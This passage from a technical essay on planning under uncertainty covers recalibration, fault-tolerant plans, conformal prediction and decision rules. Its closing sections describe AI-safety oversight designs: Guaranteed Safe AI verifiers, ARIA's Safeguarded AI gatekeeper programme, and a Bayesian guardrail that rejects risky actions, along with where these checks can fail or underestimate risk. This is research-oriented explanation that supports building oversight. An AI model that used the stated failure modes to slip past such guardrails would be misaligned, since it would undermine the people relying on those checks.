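Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities using held-out data, without retraining it. Guo and colleagues' preferred method, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. With two classes, T = 2 lowers a confidence of 99 percent to 91 percent. The ranking of the classes doesn't change. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5 to 1.3 percent.

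Recalibrating on held-out data improves calibration on average. It can't fix the disk model, because that model gives both kinds of disk the same forecast, and an adjustment based only on the forecast changes both equally. Recalibration also assumes that future cases resemble the held-out data. For rare failures, the held-out set has to be very large, since checking a forecast of 0.001 to within 10 percent takes about 660,000 cases with that forecast.

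Recalibration can still improve decisions. In Malik and colleagues' inventory experiment, a planner ordered perishable goods using sales data from a supermarket chain in Ecuador. Recalibrating its demand forecasts cut shortages from 5.4 to 2.8 percent of units shipped but raised waste from 1.0 to 2.2 percent. Together, shortages and waste fell from 20,506 units to 16,793, or 18 percent, though the paper's text gives 14 percent. The uncalibrated planner had kept waste low but allowed more shortages, even though the reward penalised both equally.

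In their robot experiments, Malik and colleagues recalibrated each component of the next state separately, because recalibrating all of them jointly is intractable without approximations. A model recalibrated this way can have the right closure rate for each of the skier's two roads and still treat the closures as independent.

An ensemble protects against errors that only some of its members make. Suppose five networks each wrongly treat one of the robot's 1,000 routes as safe, and the planner judges each route by the most pessimistic network. If the mistakes were independent, the chance that all five concerned the same route would be one in a trillion. But networks trained on the same records tend to have the same gaps. Five camera-only models would all lack the information that the rice bottle was full, and Young's results show that models can stop disagreeing while they are still ignorant.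 Ensembles may also need recalibration. When Malik and colleagues recalibrated one on a simulated running task, it reached near-optimal performance with half as many samples as the previous leading method.

Refusing to act in unfamiliar states deals with the change of data, provided the agent can recognise those states. Stern and Juba's safe learner applies a strict version of this rule, permitting an action only where past observations prove that it works. For a learned video model, someone has to choose a measure of familiarity and a cut-off, and a stricter cut-off makes the agent refuse more harmless actions. Refusal doesn't correct wrong probabilities in familiar states. It also fails when a dangerous state looks like a safe one. For example, a full opaque bottle looks the same on camera as an empty one, so the camera model rates both as equally familiar. Adding the touch sensor lets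 the agent tell them apart.

None of these methods removes the optimizer's curse. A planner that picks the lowest of many recalibrated estimates will still tend to pick one that is too low, so the chosen plan needs fresh tests, or its estimate needs to be corrected for the selection.

### When a ranking is enough

Malik and colleagues acknowledge that an uncalibrated model can still be useful if it ranks the agent's actions correctly, and there is some evidence that rough predictions can be good enough. *Same World, Different Knowledge* (2026) compares several predictors in 100 scenes with obstacles. The errors in predicted position varied widely, but paired tests found no difference in how often the controllers succeeded. With only 100 scenes, the tests could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. The controllers also succeeded only around 70 percent of the time, so the experiment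 can't show whether rough predictions are good enough when failures must be as rare as one in a thousand.

A model can rank plans correctly by risk and still be wrong about whether the safest one is safe enough. Suppose three plans fail 0.5, 1 and 3 percent of the time, and the model underestimates each risk by a factor of ten. A planner that has to carry out one of the three will still pick the safest. But suppose the planner may act only if the failure rate is at most 0.1 percent, and must otherwise ask a person. It should reject all three plans, but the model puts the first two within the limit, at 0.05 and 0.1 percent.

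A model that ranks single actions correctly by risk may still rank plans incorrectly. Suppose one plan has a single step with a 2 percent risk, and another has three steps with a 1 percent risk each. The single-step plan is safer, because the three-step plan has a total risk of about 3 percent. But suppose the model estimates the 2 percent risk at 1 percent and each 1 percent risk at 0.1 percent. It still ranks the steps correctly, but it estimates the three-step plan's total risk at only about 0.3 percent, so the planner picks the more dangerous plan.

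The same distinction applies to a language-model agent that states its confidence before starting a task. If a supervisor uses the stated confidences only to decide which results to check first, only their order matters. But if a company promises that tasks with a stated confidence of 99 percent fail at most 1 percent of the time, the number itself has to be right. Checking it takes many tasks, because even if each such task failed independently with probability 1 percent, 100 tasks would produce three or more failures about 8 percent of the time.

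## Outcome sets that leave out unlikely outcomes

A strong plan has to cope with every outcome in the model, so one rare but disastrous outcome can mean that no strong plan exists. A planner can avoid this by removing unlikely outcomes from the sets and planning for the worst case among the rest. The proof for complete outcome sets still applies to any run in which every real outcome stays inside the trimmed sets. The plan can therefore fail only if an omitted outcome occurs:

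Pr(the plan fails) ≤ Pr(an omitted outcome occurs at some step).

This guarantee is probabilistic, but the planner needs only a bound on the total probability of the outcomes it omits, not a separate probability for every outcome.

### Counting faults

Jensen, Veloso and Bryant (2004), in *Fault Tolerant Planning*, observe that uncertainty in real systems often comes from infrequent errors in actions that otherwise have one predictable result. They therefore give each action one "primary" effect, its normal result, and any number of "secondary" effects, which are faults. An n-fault tolerant plan reaches the goal in every run with at most n faults. Their example is a two-engine aircraft, which can recover from one engine failure but perhaps not from two.

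The planner finds such a plan by adding a fault counter, f, to the state. The primary effect leaves f unchanged, and a fault raises it by one. Once f reaches n, no further faults can occur in the model. The planner then runs the usual backward computation for strong plans on these larger states.

In the file example, copying normally produces a verified copy, and a fault leaves only the original. Moving the file directly normally works, but a fault loses the file. No strong plan reaches the goal "moved", but a 2-fault tolerant plan does. Under that plan, the agent copies the file and then deletes the original, retrying the copy once if it fails. After a second failure, the fault counter is at 2, so the planner treats the direct move as certain to succeed and prefers it because it takes one step instead of two. The agent therefore takes the riskiest action right after two faults, when it has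 reason to suspect the disk.

*Fault Tolerant Planning* (Domshlak, 2013) proves that if every action has at least one normal outcome, the agent can ignore the number of past faults. Wherever the plan assigns different actions to the same state, the agent can take the one intended for fewer faults, and the plan still tolerates n faults. In the file example, the agent would copy again however often copying had failed. This is the strong-cyclic plan described earlier, and it never risks the file.

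Domshlak also shows how plans change as the limit rises. A robot has to drive to a destination over roads that may give it a flat tyre. It starts without a spare but can pick one up at each of two places. If the planner assumes no faults, the robot drives straight to its destination. To tolerate one flat, it picks up the spare on its route, and to tolerate two, it first makes a detour to fetch the other spare. No plan tolerates three, because a third flat can strand the robot after it has used both spares.

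### What a fault limit is worth

Turning a fault limit into a probability requires an estimate of how often faults occur. Suppose a plan takes 100 actions and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of a fault.

| Faults the plan tolerates | Probability of more faults than that |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0.46% |
| 2 | 0.015% |

This calculation needs only an upper bound on the fault rate. The modeller doesn't have to know how likely each kind of fault is, but the model must still list every kind.

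The limit n on failed copies has to grow with the number of files. If 1 percent of copies fail, an agent that moves 1,000 files will have about ten failures on average, and the chance of two or fewer is only 0.3 percent. To keep the chance of exceeding the limit below 0.1 percent, n must be at least 21.

These figures assume that faults are independent, but a failing disk could cause hundreds in a row. The modeller can treat the disk's breakdown as one fault with a lasting effect. Jensen and colleagues do so in their model of a Belgian steel plant, where a machine that fails stays broken for the rest of the run but counts as one fault. The skier's blizzard could likewise be a single fault that closes both roads. The modeller then has to think of the common cause, as Goldman and Boddy's planner required.

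Tolerating even a single fault can be demanding. When Jensen and colleagues modeled NASA's Deep Space One spacecraft, they could include only two of the original four errors, because the electrical system had too little redundancy. They find this encouraging, since it shows that a fault-tolerant plan guarantees much more than a plan that merely might work. But the resulting plan has no guarantee against the other two errors, and the engineers would have learned more from seeing the planner fail to cover those errors than from the plan it found by leaving them out.

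Domshlak tested the idea on 30 problems in which a robot crosses a grid with safe and unsafe roads and ten spare tyres. A planner for nondeterministic actions proved that 29 of them had no strong plan. With a limit of one fault, the same planner found a plan or proved that none existed for only eight problems within ten minutes each. Domshlak then translated the problems into ordinary deterministic planning problems, and Fast Downward did this for all 30, each in under half a minute.

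The translation works because a run without faults can unfold in only one way if each action has a single normal outcome. A plan is then one main sequence of actions with recovery sequences branching off it. Domshlak proves that finding such a plan is no harder, in the worst case, than planning with deterministic actions, whereas strong planning is EXPTIME-complete. The advantage disappears if actions can have two normal outcomes.

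### Keeping only the likely actions

In fault-tolerant planning, a person labels the faults. A predictor that gives each outcome a probability makes these labels unnecessary, because the planner can keep just the outcomes whose probability is above a threshold. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) uses this method for a robot that has to cross a room without hitting a pedestrian.

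In the main example, the robot's model assumes that the person is walking towards one of two goals. The person's direction follows a bell curve centred on the goal, with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. The robot has a belief about which goal the person is walking towards, and it updates this belief as it watches.

Bansal and colleagues compare three ways to predict where the person may be a few seconds later:

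- The full reachable set contains every position the person could get to by walking in any direction.
- The Bayesian predictor computes a probability for every position and keeps an area with 95 percent of the total.
- The threshold method keeps every direction whose likelihood under the current belief is at least δ and treats all of these as equally possible. It then works out where each would lead and how it would change the robot's belief, and repeats the process from there.

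In the test, the person walks straight ahead to a third goal, midway between the two in the model. The Bayesian predictor gives the positions straight ahead too little probability, and the robot collides with the person. The threshold method includes those positions, and the robot gets past safely. The full reachable set would also be safe, but it covers so much of the room that the robot would drive inefficiently. The researchers demonstrated the same behaviour with a real TurtleBot 2 robot and a human participant. They chose the scenarios and reported no success rates over many trials, so the results show that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

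The Bayesian predictor fails because it multiplies the probabilities of successive steps. A direction with a probability of 0.2 at every step is quite plausible each time, but the probability of taking it ten times in a row is about one in ten million if the steps are independent. A threshold on the final positions may therefore remove a path that a threshold at each step would keep.

### What the threshold still requires of the model

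The threshold method requires less of the model than a full probability calculation does. Its guarantee requires only that every action with a true likelihood of at least δ also has a modelled likelihood of at least δ. The predicted set then contains every position the person can reach through a sequence of such actions.

Suppose a person can walk in four directions, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.15, the planner keeps the first three.

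| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Truth, case A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Truth, case B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The model's total variation distance from the truth is 0.2 in both cases. In case A the error does no harm, because every direction is on the correct side of the threshold. In case B the planner ignores a direction that the person takes a quarter of the time. So the model needs to rank actions correctly by likelihood near the threshold, and the threshold needs to be in the right place. The model's accuracy on the most likely actions hardly matters.

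A threshold for individual actions doesn't limit the total probability that the planner omits. With 36 possible directions and a threshold of 0.02, the planner could keep one direction and omit 35 others that together have a probability of nearly 70 percent. The guarantee also excludes rare actions by design, such as a stumble or a sudden turn. If the threshold δ is too high, the prediction can reinforce a mistaken belief. When the robot initially assigns 80 percent probability to one goal, a high threshold keeps only actions that lead towards that goal, and each predicted step raises that probability.

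Bansal and colleagues also use their method to calculate how long the robot should stay cautious. In one example, the robot starts 90 percent sure that the person is moving erratically, when the person is actually walking nearly straight. If the person takes only actions above the threshold, the robot needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90 percent sure of the truth. Until then, it can plan for both kinds of behaviour.

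### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the guessed threshold with one chosen from data. It produces prediction sets, which are meant to contain the true outcome with a stated probability, called the coverage. The common version, split conformal prediction, uses a trained predictor and a separate set of n calibration cases whose outcomes are known. Suppose the predictor estimates where a pedestrian will be in one second, n is 99, and the user wants 95 percent coverage, so the allowed miss rate α is 0.05. The procedure has four steps:

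1. Choose a score that is higher the worse an outcome fits the prediction. Here it can be the distance between the predicted position and the real one.
2. Compute the score for each calibration case.
3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, q. (The brackets mean "round up".) With 99 cases this is the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 0.6 metres.
4. For a new case, include every outcome whose score is at most q. The prediction set is a circle with a radius of 0.6 metres around the predicted position.

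If a predictor gives each outcome a probability, the score can be one minus that probability. The prediction set then contains every outcome whose probability is above a threshold, as in the pedestrian example, except that the calibration cases determine the threshold.

The guarantee is

Pr(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X is the new case, C(X) its prediction set and Y the true outcome. The proof needs only one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the n calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to come in any order. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The chance that it is among the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ smallest is therefore at least 1 − α, and in that case it is no larger than q.

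The proof does not require the predictor to be accurate. A poor predictor has large errors on the calibration cases, so q and the sets are large. An uninformative predictor could still achieve 95 percent coverage, but its circles might fill the room and leave the robot nowhere to go.

### What the coverage is an average over

Coverage is an average over cases, so high coverage overall can hide low coverage on some kinds of cases, just as calibration on average can hide poor calibration on them. In the earlier example of healthy and failing disks, a set that always contains only "moved" has 99 percent coverage overall but only 50 percent on failing disks. According to Hullman and colleagues, researchers sometimes mistakenly describe conformal prediction as giving "personalized" measures of uncertainty. No method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without assumptions about the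 distribution. Some methods guarantee it for groups chosen in advance, such as each type of disk, but they need more data.

The coverage is also an average over possible calibration samples. Suppose each sample has 999 cases and α is 0.001, so that q is the highest score in the sample. The average miss rate over many such samples is one in a thousand. But any one sample may contain no very high scores, and by the 3/n rule there is about a 5 percent chance that its miss rate is above 0.003. If a robot company calibrates once and installs the same threshold in every robot, all of its robots depend on that one sample.

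### Coverage over many steps

A plan usually has many steps, and one miss (an outcome outside its set) may be enough to ruin it. If the coverage at each step is 99 percent, then by the union bound the chance of a miss somewhere in 50 steps can be as high as 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. This worst case occurs when half the runs have exactly one miss each and the rest have none. The guarantee that all the outcomes fall inside their sets is therefore only 50 percent. If the misses were independent, the chance of no misses would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent, but the coverage guarantee doesn't ensure independence.

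To guarantee 95 percent over 50 steps in this way, the user must set α to 0.05/50 = 0.001, which requires at least 999 calibration cases. With fewer cases, the rank ⌈(n+1) × 0.999⌉ exceeds the sample size n, and Hullman and colleagues note that the procedure then sets the threshold to infinity. The set then contains every outcome, so the planner must again use the full reachable set.

The user can instead calibrate on whole trajectories. Each calibration case is then a complete run of 50 steps, and its score is the largest prediction error at any step. If the new run's score is at most q, all 50 outcomes are inside their sets, so the user doesn't need a union bound. Errors usually grow with time, so an error that is normal after 50 steps would make the circle for the first step far too large. Dividing each error by the typical error at that step, estimated from other data, avoids this.

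| Guarantee for a 50-step run | Each calibration case is | α | Fewest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | one step | 0.001 | 999 |
| 95% | a whole run | 0.05 | 19 |
| 99.9% | one step | 0.00002 | 49,999 |
| 99.9% | a whole run | 0.001 | 999 |

Nineteen runs of 50 steps contain 950 steps, so recording the minimum number of runs takes only slightly less time than recording 999 single steps. But the 999 steps have to be exchangeable with the new one, and consecutive steps from one recording usually resemble each other too closely for that, so someone might need 999 separate recordings. In practice, users will want more than the minimum number of cases, because at the minimum q is always the largest score in the sample, and one odd recording can make every set enormous.

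Single-step conformal calibration needs about a million cases to limit failures to one in 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each. Learning a distribution with five outcomes precisely enough for the same limit needs about 4 trillion trials, by the earlier formula. This comparison makes conformal prediction look better than it is, because the 4 trillion trials give accuracy for a particular action in a particular state, while the million cases give a guarantee that holds only on average.

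### When the agent's own choices change the odds

Exchangeability is plausible for X-ray images that arrive at a hospital in no particular order, but much less plausible for an agent whose actions influence which cases come next. Suppose the calibration recordings come from a robot that always stayed three metres away from pedestrians. The new prediction sets show more precisely where people will be, so the robot now passes within one metre of them. People step aside or stop, which they never did in the recordings, so the predictor's errors grow and the old threshold no longer gives 95 percent coverage. Recalibrating on data recorded with the new planner helps, but the new threshold changes the planner's behaviour again.

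The agent can also undermine the guarantee by choosing among cases, even if nobody reacts to it. Suppose a robot predicts for each of 100 routes whether it is clear or blocked:

| Prediction set | True outcome | Routes |
|---|---|---|
| {blocked} | blocked | 90 |
| {clear} | clear | 5 |
| {clear} | blocked | 5 |

The sets contain the true outcome for 95 of the 100 routes. But the robot only takes routes with the set {clear}, and half of those are blocked. A planner that searches for actions whose prediction sets contain only harmless outcomes tends to find sets that leave out the true outcome, much as a planner that searches for the lowest estimated risk finds estimates that are too low. Kiyani and colleagues list guarantees that hold separately for each chosen action as future work.

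KnowNo, a robot planner from 2023, shows one way to limit the problem. A language model proposes several possible next steps, and conformal prediction keeps those whose likelihood is above a calibrated threshold. The robot carries out the step if only one remains and asks a person to choose if there are several. For example, if two bowls could match the instruction "put the bowl in the microwave" and both options are above the threshold, the robot asks which bowl to use. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences.

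This design keeps the robot's situations close to those in the calibration data. If the calibration sequences follow correct steps, and the person always picks a correct step when asked, the robot follows correct steps for as long as its sets contain them. The first miss can lead it into a new kind of situation, but the guarantee already counts that run as a failure. The guarantee depends on new tasks resembling the calibration tasks. It also covers only the choice of steps, so a robot that chooses the right bowl may still drop it.

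Other methods respond directly to changes in the data. Hullman and colleagues mention some that weight calibration cases differently, which requires knowing how the data have shifted. Others work online and adjust the threshold after recent misses. These can recover from a change nobody predicted, but they need misses to detect it, so they suit frequent, minor errors better than rare disasters.

### Which agents should plan for the worst case in a set

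Even if a prediction set has the right coverage, an agent that plans for its worst member ignores how likely that member is. Kiyani and colleagues identify a kind of agent that loses nothing by doing so. After seeing a case x, this agent chooses an action a(x) and names a utility ν(x) that the action should achieve. It wants the average ν to be as high as possible, provided that

Pr(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

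where u(a, y) is the utility of action a when the outcome is y. The agent therefore cares about a quantile of its utility, such as the level it reaches in 95 percent of cases. In finance, this is known as value at risk.

Suppose first that the agent knows only the prediction sets and their coverage. The max-min rule picks the action whose worst utility inside the set is highest. Kiyani and colleagues prove that no other rule does better against the least favourable distribution with that coverage when α is below 0.5.

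They also prove that an agent that knows the true distribution can do equally well with a suitable set and the max-min rule. To see why, take the best possible a* and ν*, and let the set for x contain every outcome y with u(a*(x), y) ≥ ν*(x). By the condition on ν*, this set has coverage of at least 1 − α. For every outcome in the set, a*(x) yields at least ν*(x), so the max-min rule guarantees at least that much.

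An agent that maximises expected utility should use calibrated forecasts instead. The two kinds of agent can disagree sharply. In one of the paper's experiments, the agent sees a chest X-ray and picks a response, with utilities that include the following:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |

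Suppose the patient is healthy with probability 0.95 and has COVID-19 with probability 0.05. The expected utility is 9.5 for doing nothing and 4.2 for more testing, so the expected-utility agent does nothing. To reach 98 percent coverage for this patient, the outcome set must contain both conditions. The worst-case utility is then 0 for doing nothing and 4 for more testing, so the max-min agent orders a test.

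In the experiment, the agent with calibrated forecasts had the highest average utility, but it chose no action for more than 60 percent of the patients with COVID-19. With α at 0.02, Kiyani and colleagues' method reduced that share to below 10 percent, and average utility fell by less than 5 percent. In a second experiment, on film recommendations, their method with α at 0.05 recommended 75 percent fewer films that the user would rate 1 or 2 out of 5, and average utility fell by 15 percent.

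These results don't show that calibrated forecasts are unsafe in themselves. The expected-utility agent made the trade-off its utilities specified, but the researchers judged it partly by how many critical mistakes it made, which the utilities don't include. If a missed infection is much worse than an unnecessary test, a designer can put that into the utilities. But designers often find it hard to assign such numbers, and a limit on how often things go badly is easier to agree on.

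Probabilities also matter in designing the sets, because the best set depends on the true distribution as well as the utilities. The method therefore uses a predictor's estimated probabilities and then adjusts a single parameter on calibration data. If the estimates are poor, the coverage still holds, but the agent's average utility falls.

### The cost of what lies outside the set

The max-min rule ignores every outcome outside the set. This is right for an agent that cares only about a quantile, but it can be disastrous for one that cares about the average. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (Wang and Dobriban, 2026) works out how an agent should act to minimise its expected loss when it knows only that the set contains the outcome with probability at least 1 − α.

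For an action a, let ℓ_in be the worst loss inside the set and ℓ_out the worst loss outside it. The worst possible expected loss is

ℓ_in + α · max(0, ℓ_out − ℓ_in).

If an action's worst outcome is outside the set, the least favourable distribution assigns it probability α, the maximum allowed, and assigns the remaining 1 − α to the worst outcome inside the set. If the worst outcome is inside the set, the distribution assigns it probability 1. The best action is the one with the smallest expected loss under its least favourable distribution.

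Suppose an agent has copied a file and its prediction set contains only "good copy", with α = 0.01. Deleting the original leads to a loss of 0 if the copy is good and 1,000 if it is corrupt. Checking the copy again leads to a loss of 1 in either case. Under the max-min rule, the agent compares 0 with 1 and deletes the original. Wang and Dobriban's formula gives 0 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for deleting and 1 for checking, so an agent using it checks the copy again.

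The agent needs to know the worst loss outside the set, so someone still has to list the outcomes the set omits and estimate how bad they are. An outcome that nobody thought of is missing from this calculation as well. The theorem also assumes that coverage holds for every individual case, which data can't guarantee in general. Wang and Dobriban therefore tested the rule with sets whose coverage holds only on average.

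They repeated the X-ray experiment with losses in place of utilities. With losses equivalent to Kiyani and colleagues' utilities, their full method had a slightly higher average loss than Kiyani and colleagues' max-min method but made fewer critical mistakes. They then multiplied the losses for severe mistakes by ten. The max-min method now got sharply worse as α grew, while their full method stayed stable, almost eliminated critical mistakes, and had an average loss close to that of the agent with calibrated forecasts. In a toy driving problem based on street photographs, the max-min method's average loss began to rise once α exceeded about 0.03. A planner with a small α and moderate losses can therefore use either rule, but the choice matters if an omitted outcome could be catastrophic.

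### Which members are credible

Hullman and colleagues object that a prediction set doesn't show how credible each of its members is. A doctor who receives the set {pneumonia, COVID-19} can't tell whether the two are equally likely or whether one has a probability of 97 percent. Calibrated probabilities would let her weigh the possible errors by how much harm each would do. Without them, she has to find her own way of choosing between the two diagnoses, and the max-min rule may not suit her purposes.

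This is a strong objection when a person makes the decision, especially if that person has information the predictor lacks, such as the patient's account of the symptoms. It is weaker for an automatic planner with a worst-case rule, which would ignore the likelihoods anyway. A designer could show the doctor the predictor's scores with the set, but the coverage guarantee applies only to the set, so the scores may be badly calibrated.

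## What safety proposals for advanced AI ask of the world model

Some researchers want advanced AI systems to act only when a check against an explicit world model shows that the action is safe enough. Such a model has to cover power grids, laboratories and the people who use them, which are much harder to describe than a disk or a corridor.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects the outside world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the model to check the system, or each of its outputs, against the specification, and produces either a proof of compliance or a bound on the probability of a violation. The AI system can remain a black box, because the guarantee concerns the effects of its outputs.

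Under the definition, the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, include too much rather than too little. This amounts almost to a complete outcome set, but the guarantee itself can be probabilistic. When a critic wrote that advocates of the approach expect to prove failure rates of 0 percent, Martínez Suñé replied that the approach doesn't depend on such proofs and that the specification may involve probabilities of harm.

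In the paper's formal definition, a world model gives a set of distributions for each state and action:

m(s,a) ⊆ Δ(O × S),

where Δ(O × S) contains every distribution over the agent's next observation and the next state. Like an interval model, m(s,a) can be anything from one exact distribution to a plain outcome set. A modeller can therefore supply probabilities where there are data to support them and leave them out elsewhere.

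This flexibility is meant for Knightian uncertainty, the kind that nobody can express as a probability. Human behaviour is an important case. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both highly accurate and open to inspection, since such a model would be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours, some of which may involve chance, and having the verifier check that the specification holds for every one. As usual, a large outcome set restricts what the system can do; for example, a chatbot that had to be harmless whatever its users did with its advice could say very little.

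The paper's example applications need different things from the world model. For translating code between programming languages, the model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a list of what an attacker can do, so an outcome set is enough. For screening synthetic DNA orders, the model relates molecular structure to disease, and the system must keep the risk of harmful use below a stated bound, which requires at least an upper bound on a probability. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues expect mostly probabilistic models, some of them learned, plus a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions.

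### Grades of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models with probabilities, tested by whether they give enough credence to models that people wrote |
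| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, fully audited by human experts |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world |

Level 5 is the largest possible outcome set, so it needs no knowledge of the world and rules out almost every useful action. At level 4, "sound" means roughly that everything the physics allows has a counterpart in the simpler model. This is the same condition that made a strong plan's guarantee hold in reality. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that researchers have to learn from data. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of its users.

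The paper has a simple formula for allowing for errors in the model. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. Then the policy meets the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is only 37 percent. Reaching 99.9 percent takes an ε of about one in a million, the same precision the Hη bound required.

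The formula requires ε to be an upper bound on the chance of an error at each step, given that none has happened yet. If ε is only the overall error rate at each step, the union bound applies instead, and the guarantee drops to 1 − nε, which is zero here. It is also unclear where ε would come from, since nobody can run thousands of independent trials of an economy the way engineers can test a sensor.

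### The Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple initially led the programme, which began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

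Early application projects relied heavily on probabilities. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that one of nine teams planned to analyse automated business processes using probabilistic models and PRISM, an established verification tool. Another team aimed to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid.

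The programme then changed course twice. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) says that Dalrymple cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning because commercial models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon provide many of the capabilities he needed. The money went to software tools for writing models and checking proofs. Later, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports, the agency dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The first-round projects continue to their scheduled end. One team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

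Ammann (2026), the programme's new director, says in her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She still wants a modelling language that can handle deterministic, random and nondeterministic systems and represent both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. She lists "imprecise probabilistic models", which are sets of distributions, as a step beyond ordinary probabilistic ones. A specification might limit the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the AI system did nothing.

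By late 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. It had also opened a rolling call for software with machine-checked proofs of its key security properties. ARIA wants these proofs to state their threat models and assumptions clearly, and a separate team will attack each system to test it.

These projects mostly need outcome sets. A threat model lists what an attacker can do, and the proof has to cover every item on the list. Past frequencies are of little use because attackers look for whatever weakness the defender considered unlikely. As good evidence that such proofs can work, Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware,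 whose behavior the proofs assumed. Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to examine those most carefully.

### A guardrail built from rival theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action before an AI system takes it. Each of the guardrail's many candidate theories of the world gives a probability that the action will cause harm, and the guardrail rejects the action if a cautious estimate of the risk exceeds a limit.

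The paper assumes that one of the theories is correct, but which one is unknown. Averaging the theories' estimates can hide a danger that only the correct theory predicts. Taking the highest estimate is safe, but it allows any far-fetched theory to rule out an action. The method therefore takes the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible after the data.

To decide which ones are plausible, the guardrail sorts the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose an agent is about to move a file:

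| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of losing the file |
|---|---|---|
| The disk is sound | 0.90 | 0% |
| The disk is worn | 0.09 | 1% |
| The disk is failing | 0.01 | 50% |

Averaging gives a risk of about 0.6 percent. With α = 0.05, the guardrail drops the third theory because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1. Its risk estimate is then 1 percent. With α = 0.003, the guardrail keeps all three theories, and its estimate is 50 percent.

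The proof starts from a fact about Bayesian updating. Let p* be the prior probability of the true theory. If the data come from that theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior never falls below δp*, however long the agent collects data. (The reason is the gambler argument behind confidence sequences.) Now choose α below δp*. The combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1, so a theory with a posterior of at least δp* always passes the test. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail keeps the true theory at every step, and

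true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept.

If the three theories about the disk started out equally likely, 99 percent confidence requires α below 0.0033, so the guardrail has to use the 50 percent estimate. With α = 0.05, the confidence is just under 85 percent.

This result doesn't require independent data, so it covers an agent whose choices affect what it observes. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent data. In that result, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory, then uses the theory with the largest product. After enough observations, that theory never understates the risk, but the theorem doesn't specify how many are needed.

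Both results assume that the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior above zero. For dependent data, someone also has to choose α without knowing p*, since knowing p* would mean knowing which theory is true. A lower bound on p* therefore plays a similar role to the minimum probability, p_min, in learning outcome sets, and data can't confirm either. With a million equally likely theories, 99 percent confidence requires α below one in a hundred million, so the guardrail would keep almost every theory that the evidence hadn't decisively refuted.

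Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden pattern of ten bits determined which features were rewarded. If a single reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so seeking high rewards conflicted with staying safe. An episode lasted at most 25 pulls, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

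With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The 1,024 possible patterns had equal priors, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any α above about 0.001. At large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of levers that had a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion.

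Even a guardrail that used the true pattern allowed many explosions when the limit was 10 percent per pull. Taking a 10 percent risk 25 times gives a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion (1 − 0.9²⁵).

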